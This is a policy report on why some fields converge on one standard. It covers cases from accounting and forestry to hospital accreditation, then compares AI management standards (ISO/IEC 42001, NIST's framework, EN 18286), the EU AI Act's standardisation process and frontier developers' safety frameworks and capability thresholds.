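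But small countries also find it harder to refuse their lenders. Boolaky, Tawiah and Soobaroyen (2020), in *Why Do African Countries Adopt IFRS?*, studied all 54 African countries from 2010 to 2015 and found evidence that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund influenced adoption. Ramanna and Sletten controlled for World Bank reviews in their earlier period, which reduces the problem, but lenders can also apply pressure in other ways. Some adoption that seems to be driven by network benefits may therefore be a response to pressure from lenders.

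The electronics and clothing codes both dealt with working conditions at suppliers in poorer countries, and in both industries some famous brands were much more exposed to scandal than other firms. Electronics still ended up with one standard, so a field can do so even when its firms are unequally exposed. The industries differed in how concentrated they were, what role campaigners played and how strict their first codes were, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these three differences. Timing may also have mattered, because the electronics firms could learn from the clothing industry's conflicts.

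Electronics was also concentrated at two stages. Fransen and Conzelmann note that both its brands and its manufacturing suppliers were fewer and more clustered than in clothing. In coffee, only the roasters were concentrated, while the growers were small and scattered. This might help explain why big buyers produced one standard in electronics but not in coffee, though the coffee labels also had a head start on the roasters.

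ISO 15489 and ISO 30301 both cover records management, but only ISO 30301 contains requirements that an auditor can check. ISO 15489, which sets out general principles, is the profession's common reference, while ISO 30301 seems to have few users. This suggests that countries and organisations accept principles more readily than obligations.

Age is an alternative explanation. ISO 15489 appeared in 2001 and ISO 30301 in 2011, and Oliver and Foscarini thought this probably influenced how much teachers used each one. One teacher they surveyed said the newer series was hard to teach because almost no one had put it into practice. Price is a less convincing explanation. Several respondents complained about having to buy ISO's standards, but ISO charges for both, including 100 Swiss francs for ISO 30301.

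ISO 9001 also complicates the lesson from records management, because it sets requirements that auditors check and has more certificates than any other ISO management standard. It lets firms choose their own quality targets, and large customers demanded the certificate. ISO 30301 gives organisations similar freedom, but few customers ask for it.

### Which drivers have the best support?

Undemanding wording is the best-supported driver. The table has a "yes" for it in four of the six fields with one standard and in none of the others, and the comparison of ISO 14001 with EMAS also supports it. Undemanding wording gives few users a reason to leave or to start a rival. But it doesn't make anyone want the standard, and it can fail in a scattered industry. Forestry ended up divided even though the American timber industry had started its lenient Tree Farm System in 1941.

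Whether a field has one accepted standard-setter matches the outcome in all ten fields, which is more consistent, but it is weaker evidence about causes because having one accepted standard-setter is so close to having one dominant standard.

An outside requirement, strong network benefits and industrial concentration each matter in some kinds of field. A requirement is decisive when one authority can exclude anyone who ignores it, as securities regulators and card networks can. Authorities that require or favour different standards help keep a field divided. For example, public forest owners in Germany disagree about certificates, and the EU has its own rules on sustainability reporting. A government can also create a competing standard, as Indonesia did with its national standard for palm oil (SciPod). So the table's "yes" for accounting depends less on governments having acted than on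 most of them choosing the same standard.

Network benefits matter most when strangers have to rely on the same document, as investors do with accounts and buyers with a supplier's quality certificate. A forest owner seems to gain little when another owner chooses the same certificate, except that buyers come to recognise the label.

Industry concentration matters when companies write the standard themselves. It played no visible part in accounting or quality management, which have thousands or millions of users. Helou (2014) provides some independent support in *The Political Economy of Social Markets*. He studied coffee in depth and ten other markets more briefly, and concluded that standards multiply where power in the industry is decentralised and the market has distinct segments. Stricter standards tend to take the expensive end of a market and laxer ones the mainstream. On his account,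 varied customers can support several standards even if producers would prefer one, a factor missing from the table.

Helou's account of the diamond industry also suggests that involving campaigners doesn't always split a field, since companies, advocacy groups and governments created the dominant system together. Governments can enforce an agreement that companies and campaigners could not sustain alone, so this case may not apply to industries where governments aren't involved.

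There is little evidence that a standard comes to dominate because companies are equally exposed to scandal or because auditors profit from it. Equal exposure fits the cases of chemicals and payment cards, but a standard came to dominate electronics without it. Equal exposure may help companies cooperate once other conditions are right.

Auditors help popular standards spread, and certification is a big business. China had 1,214 certification bodies in 2025, with revenue of 59.1 billion yuan across all kinds of certificate (GMT8 Press, *The statistical data on China's certification, accreditation, inspection, and testing*, 2026). But auditors can also earn fees from rival standards, and a client that holds two certificates may pay for two audits. Auditors also tend to follow demand. At the Swiss certifier SQS, the standards for quality, the environment, and health and safety have accounted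 for 66% to 70% of all certifications over the last five years. Certifiers could profit from ISO 30301 just as they do from ISO 9001, but that hasn't been enough to make it popular.

Teaching a standard within a profession is a more likely driver of its dominance than selling audits, because training is slow to undo. The evidence comes mainly from records management, where teachers rely on ISO 15489, and it concerns concepts more than daily practice.

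### Are there only two routes to one standard?

These findings suggest that a field gets one standard either when an authority mandates it or when a concentrated industry agrees on something undemanding. Accounting fits the first case, and chemicals and electronics fit the second. Payment cards combine the two, because a handful of companies agreed on a standard and could impose it on every shop that took their cards.

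ISO 9001 and ISO 15489 fit neither route well. ISO 9001 spread because many buyers separately demanded it, and its users come from every industry. There was even less pressure to adopt ISO 15489. Both standards were general enough for very different organisations, came from a body whose members were national standards institutes, and had no strong international rival at the time. This looks like a third route, in which users converge because a trusted body offers an acceptable text early enough.

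The proposition also needs tighter conditions, because a mandate reaches only as far as the authority's power. The United States can therefore have one accounting standard and most of the world another. For one standard to dominate across countries, network benefits or political pressure must lead governments to choose it. In sustainability reporting, authorities disagree about what the reports are for, which the business school HEC Paris lists among the hurdles to convergence.

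To dominate a field, an industry agreement has to come before strong rivals do. The coffee roasters' undemanding 4C code resembled such an agreement, but Fairtrade, organic and other labels already had loyal buyers, so 4C became one more competitor.

### A counterexample: hospital accreditation in the United States

American hospitals must meet the requirements of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to receive its payments. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, accepts accreditation by an approved private body as proof. Few hospitals can afford to lose Medicare's money, yet there is more than one approved accreditor, so a mandate does not always produce a single standard.

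CMS approves any national accreditor that shows its requirements are at least as strict as Medicare's, and makes it reapply at least every six years (CMS). A recent list covering all types of health provider included nine approved Medicare accreditors (CMS). CMS renewed its approval of The Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor (*Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission*, 2025).

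The Joint Commission was responsible for 2,891 hospital surveys in fiscal 2019, according to PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress*, or about 87% of the total for the four accrediting bodies. DNV had 286, the Healthcare Facilities Accreditation Program had 89 and the Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality had 68. The Healthcare Facilities Accreditation Program is the oldest of the approved hospital programmes, so being first was not enough to make it dominant.

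The Joint Commission's lead is probably due in part to an earlier mandate. The 1965 Medicare law recognised its accreditation directly, a special status that Congress voted to end in 2008. If the mandate did help, a standard can keep most of its users for years after the government stops favouring it, just as QWERTY stayed in use after the problem that shaped it was gone.

The Joint Commission's standard isn't strictly dominant, because a hospital can choose another accreditor and still satisfy Medicare. The government has mandated a common minimum and left several private standards to compete above it. It still supervises that competition, and in June 2026 CMS published a rule on the oversight of accreditors and their conflicts of interest, which takes effect in June 2027. *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), by the accreditor ACHC, predicts very little impact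 on the organisations ACHC accredits. A mandate therefore leads to one standard only if the authority names a particular text, because rivals can last if it accepts any standard that meets a minimum.

### How far can these comparisons be trusted?

Seven drivers, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and ten fields can show at most ten of those combinations. Many explanations will therefore fit the table equally well. The fields have also influenced one another, as Turcotte and colleagues found for coffee, forestry and clothing, so they provide less evidence than ten independent cases would.

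Failed standards are easy to forget. ISO 14001 replaced a British standard, BS 7750, in 1996, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Number of EMAS and ISO 14001 registered enterprises*, and other European national standards for environmental management disappeared too. Some standards are never created. At a 2011 workshop that Helou attended, an association of infant formula makers, whose members included Nestlé and Danone, considered a voluntary standard stricter than the World Health Organization's guidelines, but it had not created one by April 2014. A study of existing standards would miss this attempt, which may show how hard it is for large companies to agree on something demanding. If many lenient standards also failed early and went unrecorded, leniency helps less than the table suggests.

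Another problem is that concentration, leniency and the absence of campaigners tend to occur together, and adding more fields to the original four industries does little to separate their effects. ISO 15489 comes close to showing that a lenient text can unite scattered users without pressure from a regulator or large buyers, but it governs a profession's concepts and costs its users little.

The results also depend on how we define dominance after seeing the outcomes. We count records management as having one standard because its concepts are shared, but governments use several specifications for software. We count chemicals as having one despite uneven practice and despite ChemStewards, an American programme that Fransen and Conzelmann set aside because it lacks global reach. If we counted both fields as divided, lenient or general wording would be marked "yes" in two of the four fields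 with one standard and in two of the six without. The best-supported driver would then be only weakly associated with dominance.

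## Which general standards for AI management compete today?

Suppose a French company sells software that ranks job applicants. Several published texts could help it show customers and regulators that it manages the software responsibly. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard from ISO and IEC. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. EN 18286 is a European standard that supports the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

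| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2023 | January 2023 | 2026 |
| Intended users | Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI | Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Who sets the goals | Mostly the organisation | Mostly the organisation | The AI Act |
| Usual proof | An outside auditor's certificate | None | The provider's own assessment |
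| Legal recognition | A few laws mention it | Some US state laws mention it | Presumption of compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act |

The company could use all three, and none is dominant. An ISO certificate does not satisfy EU regulators, and a customer in Texas has little reason to ask for EN 18286.

### A certificate for the company, not the software

ISO/IEC 42001 adds requirements about AI to the structure that ISO's other management standards share. A company that adopts it must assess the risks of its AI systems and also their possible effects on individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting the data behind a system and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out.

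An auditor would check that the French company had assessed how its software might treat older applicants, chosen suitable controls and followed them. But the standard sets no limit on how much lower the software may rank older applicants, so a company could be certified even if its software treated them badly. The certificate is therefore evidence of how the company manages its AI, and only indirect evidence about the software itself.

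Large suppliers adopted the standard early. Amazon's cloud business was certified by the end of 2024, and the AI developer Anthropic by January 2025. The ISO Survey has counted the standard's certificates only once, so it cannot yet show how quickly certification is spreading.

### A framework without certificates

NIST's framework divides the work into four functions. Under "govern", the French company would decide who answers for the software. Under "map", it would describe how employers use the software and whom it could harm. Under "measure", it would test for problems, for example by comparing the rankings of men and women with similar experience. Under "manage", it would decide which problems to fix first and whether to withdraw the product. The framework lists 72 desired outcomes under these functions, but each organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

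NIST does not certify companies against its framework, so a company's claim to follow it may mean almost anything. The framework is also free, which makes it easy to adopt alongside another standard. NIST has published a table matching the framework's outcomes to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that has done the work for one has done much of it for the other. In the switching model, this compatibility allows both to remain in use.

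State laws have given the framework some legal weight. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which legislators later postponed, named both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 and also accepted equivalents. A law that accepts any adequate standard leaves room for several, as with American hospital accreditation.

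The framework also depends on US politics. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Foreign regulators may hesitate to rely on a text that another government can rewrite.

### China's two approaches

China has adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001 as its national standard GB/T 45081-2024, so a Chinese company and a French one can build the same AI management system. If China's certifiers promote this standard as widely as they have promoted ISO 9001, they could give ISO a lead that no other AI management standard could easily match.

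China writes its own rules for the content of AI services. GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets security requirements for generative AI services, including checks on training data and on the model's answers. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The "T" marks a voluntary standard, but few companies can ignore it, because they must give regulators a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and the standard describes what to assess. GB 45438-2025, which is compulsory, requires labels on AI-generated content. Records management divided in a similar way, with shared concepts and separate national specifications.

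### Why did the EU write its own text?

The AI Act places the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Like much EU product law since 1985, it states general requirements and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

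ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious candidate for Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. But in May 2024 the AI Office, the European Commission department that oversees the Act, indicated that the ISO standard did not fully match the Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post by adamleonsmith on the draft European standard. The Commission has since explained that the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in what a management system is for.

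ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company usually judges against its own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a fault in the French company's software rejected every applicant over 50, the Act would treat this as a threat to their fundamental rights, whatever the company's objectives were. A company using ISO/IEC 42001 should notice the problem too, because it must consider effects on individuals, but it has more freedom to decide how much those effects matter.

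Letting providers choose their own controls was another obstacle. adamleonsmith notes that a harmonised standard may not let the provider make arbitrary decisions, such as selecting from the ISO list. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards also calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The flexibility that helps a management standard spread across industries can therefore make it unsuitable as proof of legal compliance. In the earlier comparison, general wording was the best-supported explanation for why standards became dominant, but here it kept the leading international standard out of a large market for legal compliance.

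The EU built ISO 14001's requirements into EMAS, its own environmental management scheme. For AI, it commissioned a separate standard, but the draft included annexes matching its structure to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, and notes for companies already using ISO/IEC 42001. A company with an ISO certificate can reuse some of its work, though it still has to meet the European standard separately to get the legal benefit.

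### What EN 18286 covers

In EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the whole AI Act, which adamleonsmith expects will surprise people used to ordinary quality management. The Commission asked for the standard to cover all of Article 17. Under that article, a provider needs a strategy for complying with the law and procedures for designing, testing and changing its systems. It must control how it collects, labels and stores data. It also needs procedures for monitoring systems after sale, reporting serious incidents, keeping records and assigning responsibility to managers and staff.

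The presumption of compliance concerns Article 17 only. A provider's quality system must include the risk management that Article 9 requires, for example, but following EN 18286 does not prove that its risk management is good enough. The joint European committee is writing separate standards for most of the other duties:

| Article of the AI Act | Subject |
|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management |
| 10 | Data governance |
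| 12 | Record-keeping and logging |
| 13 | Information for users |
| 14 | Human oversight |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 17 | Quality management system (EN 18286) |
| 43 | Procedures for assessing compliance |

As of October 2026, only the standard for Article 17 of the EU's AI Act was finished, according to European Parliament Research's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, so the EU relies on a code of practice for them, which gives no presumption of compliance.

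Most providers of high-risk systems can check their own quality system under the Act's internal control procedure. A second procedure, for certain biometric systems, involves an outside assessor called a notified body. EN 18286 could therefore become widely used in Europe without producing many certificates, so a count of certificates would understate its influence compared with ISO/IEC 42001.

### From request to legal force

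The table shows how EN 18286 gained its legal status. The dates of adoption and legal effect come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards by April 2025 |
| October 2024 | The standards bodies approve a project to write the quality management text |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
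| October 2025 | The standards bodies adopt an accelerated procedure |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry on the draft |
| 12 July 2026 | The standards bodies adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard gains legal effect |

The Commission sent its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, Europe's general and electrotechnical standards bodies, which had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, so the drafters began before they knew the final legal text. The project for EN 18286 started about 17 months after the request, and five months after the AI Office raised doubts about ISO/IEC 42001. CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines.

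In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist for harmonised standards. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Fixing such problems by consensus among many national delegations is slow.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two bodies' technical boards agreed on 14–16 October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Each draft would then go to its working group for comments, and then to a public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows and deal with any comments in the next edition. They aimed to have the standards ready by the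 end of 2026.

The shortcut saves time, but a standard could gain legal force with known objections left for a later revision. National members can still reject a draft at the enquiry, so only objections that did not persuade enough countries to vote against it would be left.

Countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment on the draft of EN 18286, and organisations with a formal link to the committee could also comment. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final text in July 2026, but companies following it had no presumption of compliance until the Commission assessed the standard and published its reference. The Commission did so through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a clearer way for companies to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17.

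### Missing standards moved the law's deadlines

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but no harmonised standard had legal effect by that date. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
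| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation cites the late standards as a reason for the delay, along with the late arrival of national authorities and guidance, so we can't attribute the whole postponement to CEN and CENELEC. Still, a legislature had to move its deadlines partly because private organisations had not finished their texts. Accounting law usually avoids this problem by requiring standards that already exist.

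The high-risk rules will not apply to the French company's new products until December 2027. If it sells a system before then, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies some reason to launch early, and late standards could affect which products are exempt long after the standards arrive.

The Omnibus also calls on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of existing product laws, which could spare a maker of medical devices from proving the same thing twice. The EU will write AI requirements for machinery into its separate machinery law, but manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards until equivalents exist. European industries may therefore end up with related but different standards.

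If the standards bodies fail, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it judged the finished standards inadequate. This threat gives the standards bodies a reason to deliver, but a weak one if the Commission would rather wait.

### Who writes the rules, and who can watch?

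In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, about how the Commission was overseeing the AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the committee. It wanted the public to see experts' affiliations, the clients of participating consultants, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

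European court rulings strengthened the campaigners' case. In the 2016 James Elliott Construction case, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose such standards on request. The campaigners thought the same principles should apply while experts are writing the standards.

The Commission disagreed. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard, so the rulings do not cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members. The Commission said it held no record of experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person.

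The dispute over industry's influence is hard to settle. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But consultants who work for technology companies might describe themselves as independent, and the complaint was partly about consultants who do not name their clients. The figure is also difficult to check because the results are on a platform that outsiders cannot enter.

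Outside interests have a formal place in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on the quality and risk management standards. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the working groups. ANEC welcomed EN 18286 in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) and said it had contributed from the beginning. ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly monitors the work.

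These groups depend on public money. Across all areas of standardisation, the EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000. A large technology company can pay its own engineers to attend the meetings for years. The Commission accepts that the length and cost of the process make it hard for these groups to take part, but argues that the work needs technical expertise from industry, whose companies will also be the main users.

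The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude employees of AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a reasonable objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it does not explain why experts could not disclose their employers. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

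### The Commission's control and the standards bodies' reply

The Commission can influence a harmonised standard at several stages but does not write it. It decides what to request and can require reports every six months. Seven of its officials have joined JTC 21 as non-voting observers who advise on the law and comment on drafts. The Commission assesses the finished text and can refuse to publish the reference. Afterwards, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's legal recognition.

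These powers mainly concern whether a standard meets the law's requirements. They give the Commission less control over how openly the experts work, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules. Under those rules, working documents should not leave the bodies cooperating in the work. A code of conduct also discourages participants from revealing who took part in a discussion, or who those people work for, without consent.

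CEN and CENELEC replied that their process includes a public enquiry, open to all interested parties through the national members, and that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards. They cited a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. They have also defended the accelerated procedure as temporary and said that JTC 21 has the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. People can therefore learn about the work and comment on drafts, but the reply does not meet the demand to know who is writing the drafts and what the drafters argue.

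On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that important questions about transparency remained. In the letter, published with the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

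The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she also encouraged the Commission to use its influence to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. She publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

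The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on her suggestions, and the Commission has limited ways to press the standards bodies. It could refuse to recognise a finished standard, but that would hurt the companies waiting to use it and might delay the law again. The Commission could press for openness with less disruption by attaching conditions to future requests, such as a duty to publish who took part, provided that the standards bodies accepted them.

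## Is there a shared standard for the safety of the most capable AI models?

No shared standard exists yet. Developers, governments and an industry body have published rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but under these rules each company chooses most of its own tests and limits. The standards ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 govern how a company manages its AI but set no limit on what a model may be able to do.

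Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A technical safety standard would require the developer to test for this capability, and would specify the test questions, how many attempts the model gets and which software tools it may use. It would define which result counts as dangerous and what safeguard must follow, such as filters on the model's answers or stronger protection against theft of the model. It would also name someone outside the company to check the work.

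The table shows how current rules deal with these matters. Much of the information on the EU code and NIST comes from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026), a survey of the field.

| Rules | Which dangers | How to test | What triggers safeguards | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Mostly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research | Each company's own tests | Capability thresholds that each company words for itself | Company executives, sometimes with outside reviewers |
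| EU code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Model evaluations and risk modelling, with details left to the company | The company's own limits, plus a safety margin | Outside assessors in some cases; the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Left to the company | Left to the company | State authorities |
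| Frontier Model Forum | Severe risks that its members track | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance | Nobody |
| UK AI Security Institute | Severe risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control | Guidance and its own tests | No fixed thresholds | The institute tests some models |
| NIST's profile for generative AI | Risks of generative AI in general | Voluntary guidance on testing before and after release | Left to the company | Recommends outside assessors in some cases |

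### What the rules have in common

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The other leading developers have since written their own. Most frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which require the company to apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, several developers strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed such a threshold.

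OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes the company's approach to safety as "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards", and names ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It uses firmer wording for the company's information security programme, which it describes as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards, and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. An auditor can check whether a company conforms to ISO 27001, but it is hard to see how anyone could check whether ISO 42001 has "informed" its work.

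Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, suggests that outside bodies such as "standards-setting organizations, auditors, etc." could review developers' safety arguments until governments take over, though most of these bodies don't exist yet. To protect against theft, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a level in a scheme from the research organisation RAND, once models reach certain capabilities.

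Under the EU code, a company must set limits on acceptable risk, leave a margin for error, and explain in a report why it went ahead with a release. It can express its risk estimates as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so two companies could both comply and publish results that nobody can compare. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) details one of the code's commitments, which requires companies to assign staff to four roles (risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give them enough money, information and computing power. These duties resemble those in a management system standard.

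California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but the law doesn't name any. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. These laws therefore hold companies to their own frameworks, which still differ from one another. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both California's law and the EU code, which suggests that the two are compatible, at least for a company that can choose its own thresholds.

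The US government wants a federal law that would override state rules. Anthropic has argued that Congress should do this only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes, including testing for catastrophic risks and licensing the evaluators.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, writes guidance on topics including how to set thresholds and choose baselines. It can revise this guidance faster than a formal standards body could, but companies are free to ignore it. Chinese candidates for a shared standard include the risk management framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, who issued version 2.0 in July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

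### Would one model cross every company's threshold?

The leading developers track similar dangers but describe the thresholds for them differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists their thresholds for cyberattacks side by side.

| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | None |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale |
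| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes existing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm would result. A model that automates attacks on well-defended targets would therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level, but it might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold if few criminals could access it. Anthropic deferred its decision on a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026, although it still tests for cyber capabilities.

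These differences affect decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. A few weeks earlier, Anterola and colleagues had found that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had an equivalent of OpenAI's critical level, so the same finding at either company would not have triggered the same rule.

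The companies also measure from different starting points. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares a model's help with a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. For Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, the comparison is with a world without generative AI. A given model seems to provide more help when the starting point is earlier.

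Anterola and colleagues propose translating misuse thresholds into expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the public release of a new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so the release adds $80 million. If giving access only to vetted customers cut the added harm to a quarter, the restricted release would add $20 million. A common limit of $50 million in added harm would allow the restricted release and forbid the public one. Any company could still set a stricter limit for itself.

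The numbers are hard to find. One estimate puts annual damage from cybercrime worldwide at $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose many of their other figures themselves, for illustration. They found too little evidence to set a limit for biological weapons. They had more success with AI that speeds up AI research, because all three companies' thresholds can be expressed as a rate of progress.

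### Why a company hesitates to be strict alone

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to keeping the risks from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations itself in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

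In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI prefers this honesty to commitments that a company wouldn't keep. But it also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable, and a common minimum standard would ease the worry about other developers.

The texts also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas ISO took 11 years to replace its last edition of ISO 9001. Some changes were small clarifications, but one revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A standard that copied the February wording would have been out of date by the end of May.

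### Capability is not the same as risk

Other industries state how much risk they will accept. In American aviation, the regulator requires every manufacturer to keep the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at or below one in a billion per hour of flight.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. The danger a capability poses also depends on who has access to the model and how well its targets can defend themselves. Safety frameworks often lack the safety margins that the EU code requires, and they rarely explain how to combine several moderate risks into one judgment about a model.

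Many companies judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Suppose each developer accepts a new model if it is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. After seven releases at that limit, the risk has nearly doubled, though every company has followed its own rule. Ziosi and colleagues therefore warn that risk could rise across the industry without anyone noticing.

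They sort the unsolved problems into three types. In the first, scientists don't agree on the answer, as with how to design tests that stay valid while models improve. In the second, frontier AI fits badly with established risk management. In the third, the principles are clear but companies apply them poorly or inconsistently, as with the criteria for accepting a risk. Standard-setters could probably make progress on the third type first, because they can tell companies to report their baselines and margins in the same format before anyone knows the best way to test a model.

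Ziosi and colleagues also find that outsiders know much less about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release it. This gap is serious because companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. A standard that applied only at public release would miss that period.

### Can a structured argument replace a fixed test?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry began using them formally in 1965, and other industries followed. The company decides how to show that its system is safe, and a reviewer judges whether the argument holds. This approach suits a fast-changing technology because the rules do not have to list particular tests.

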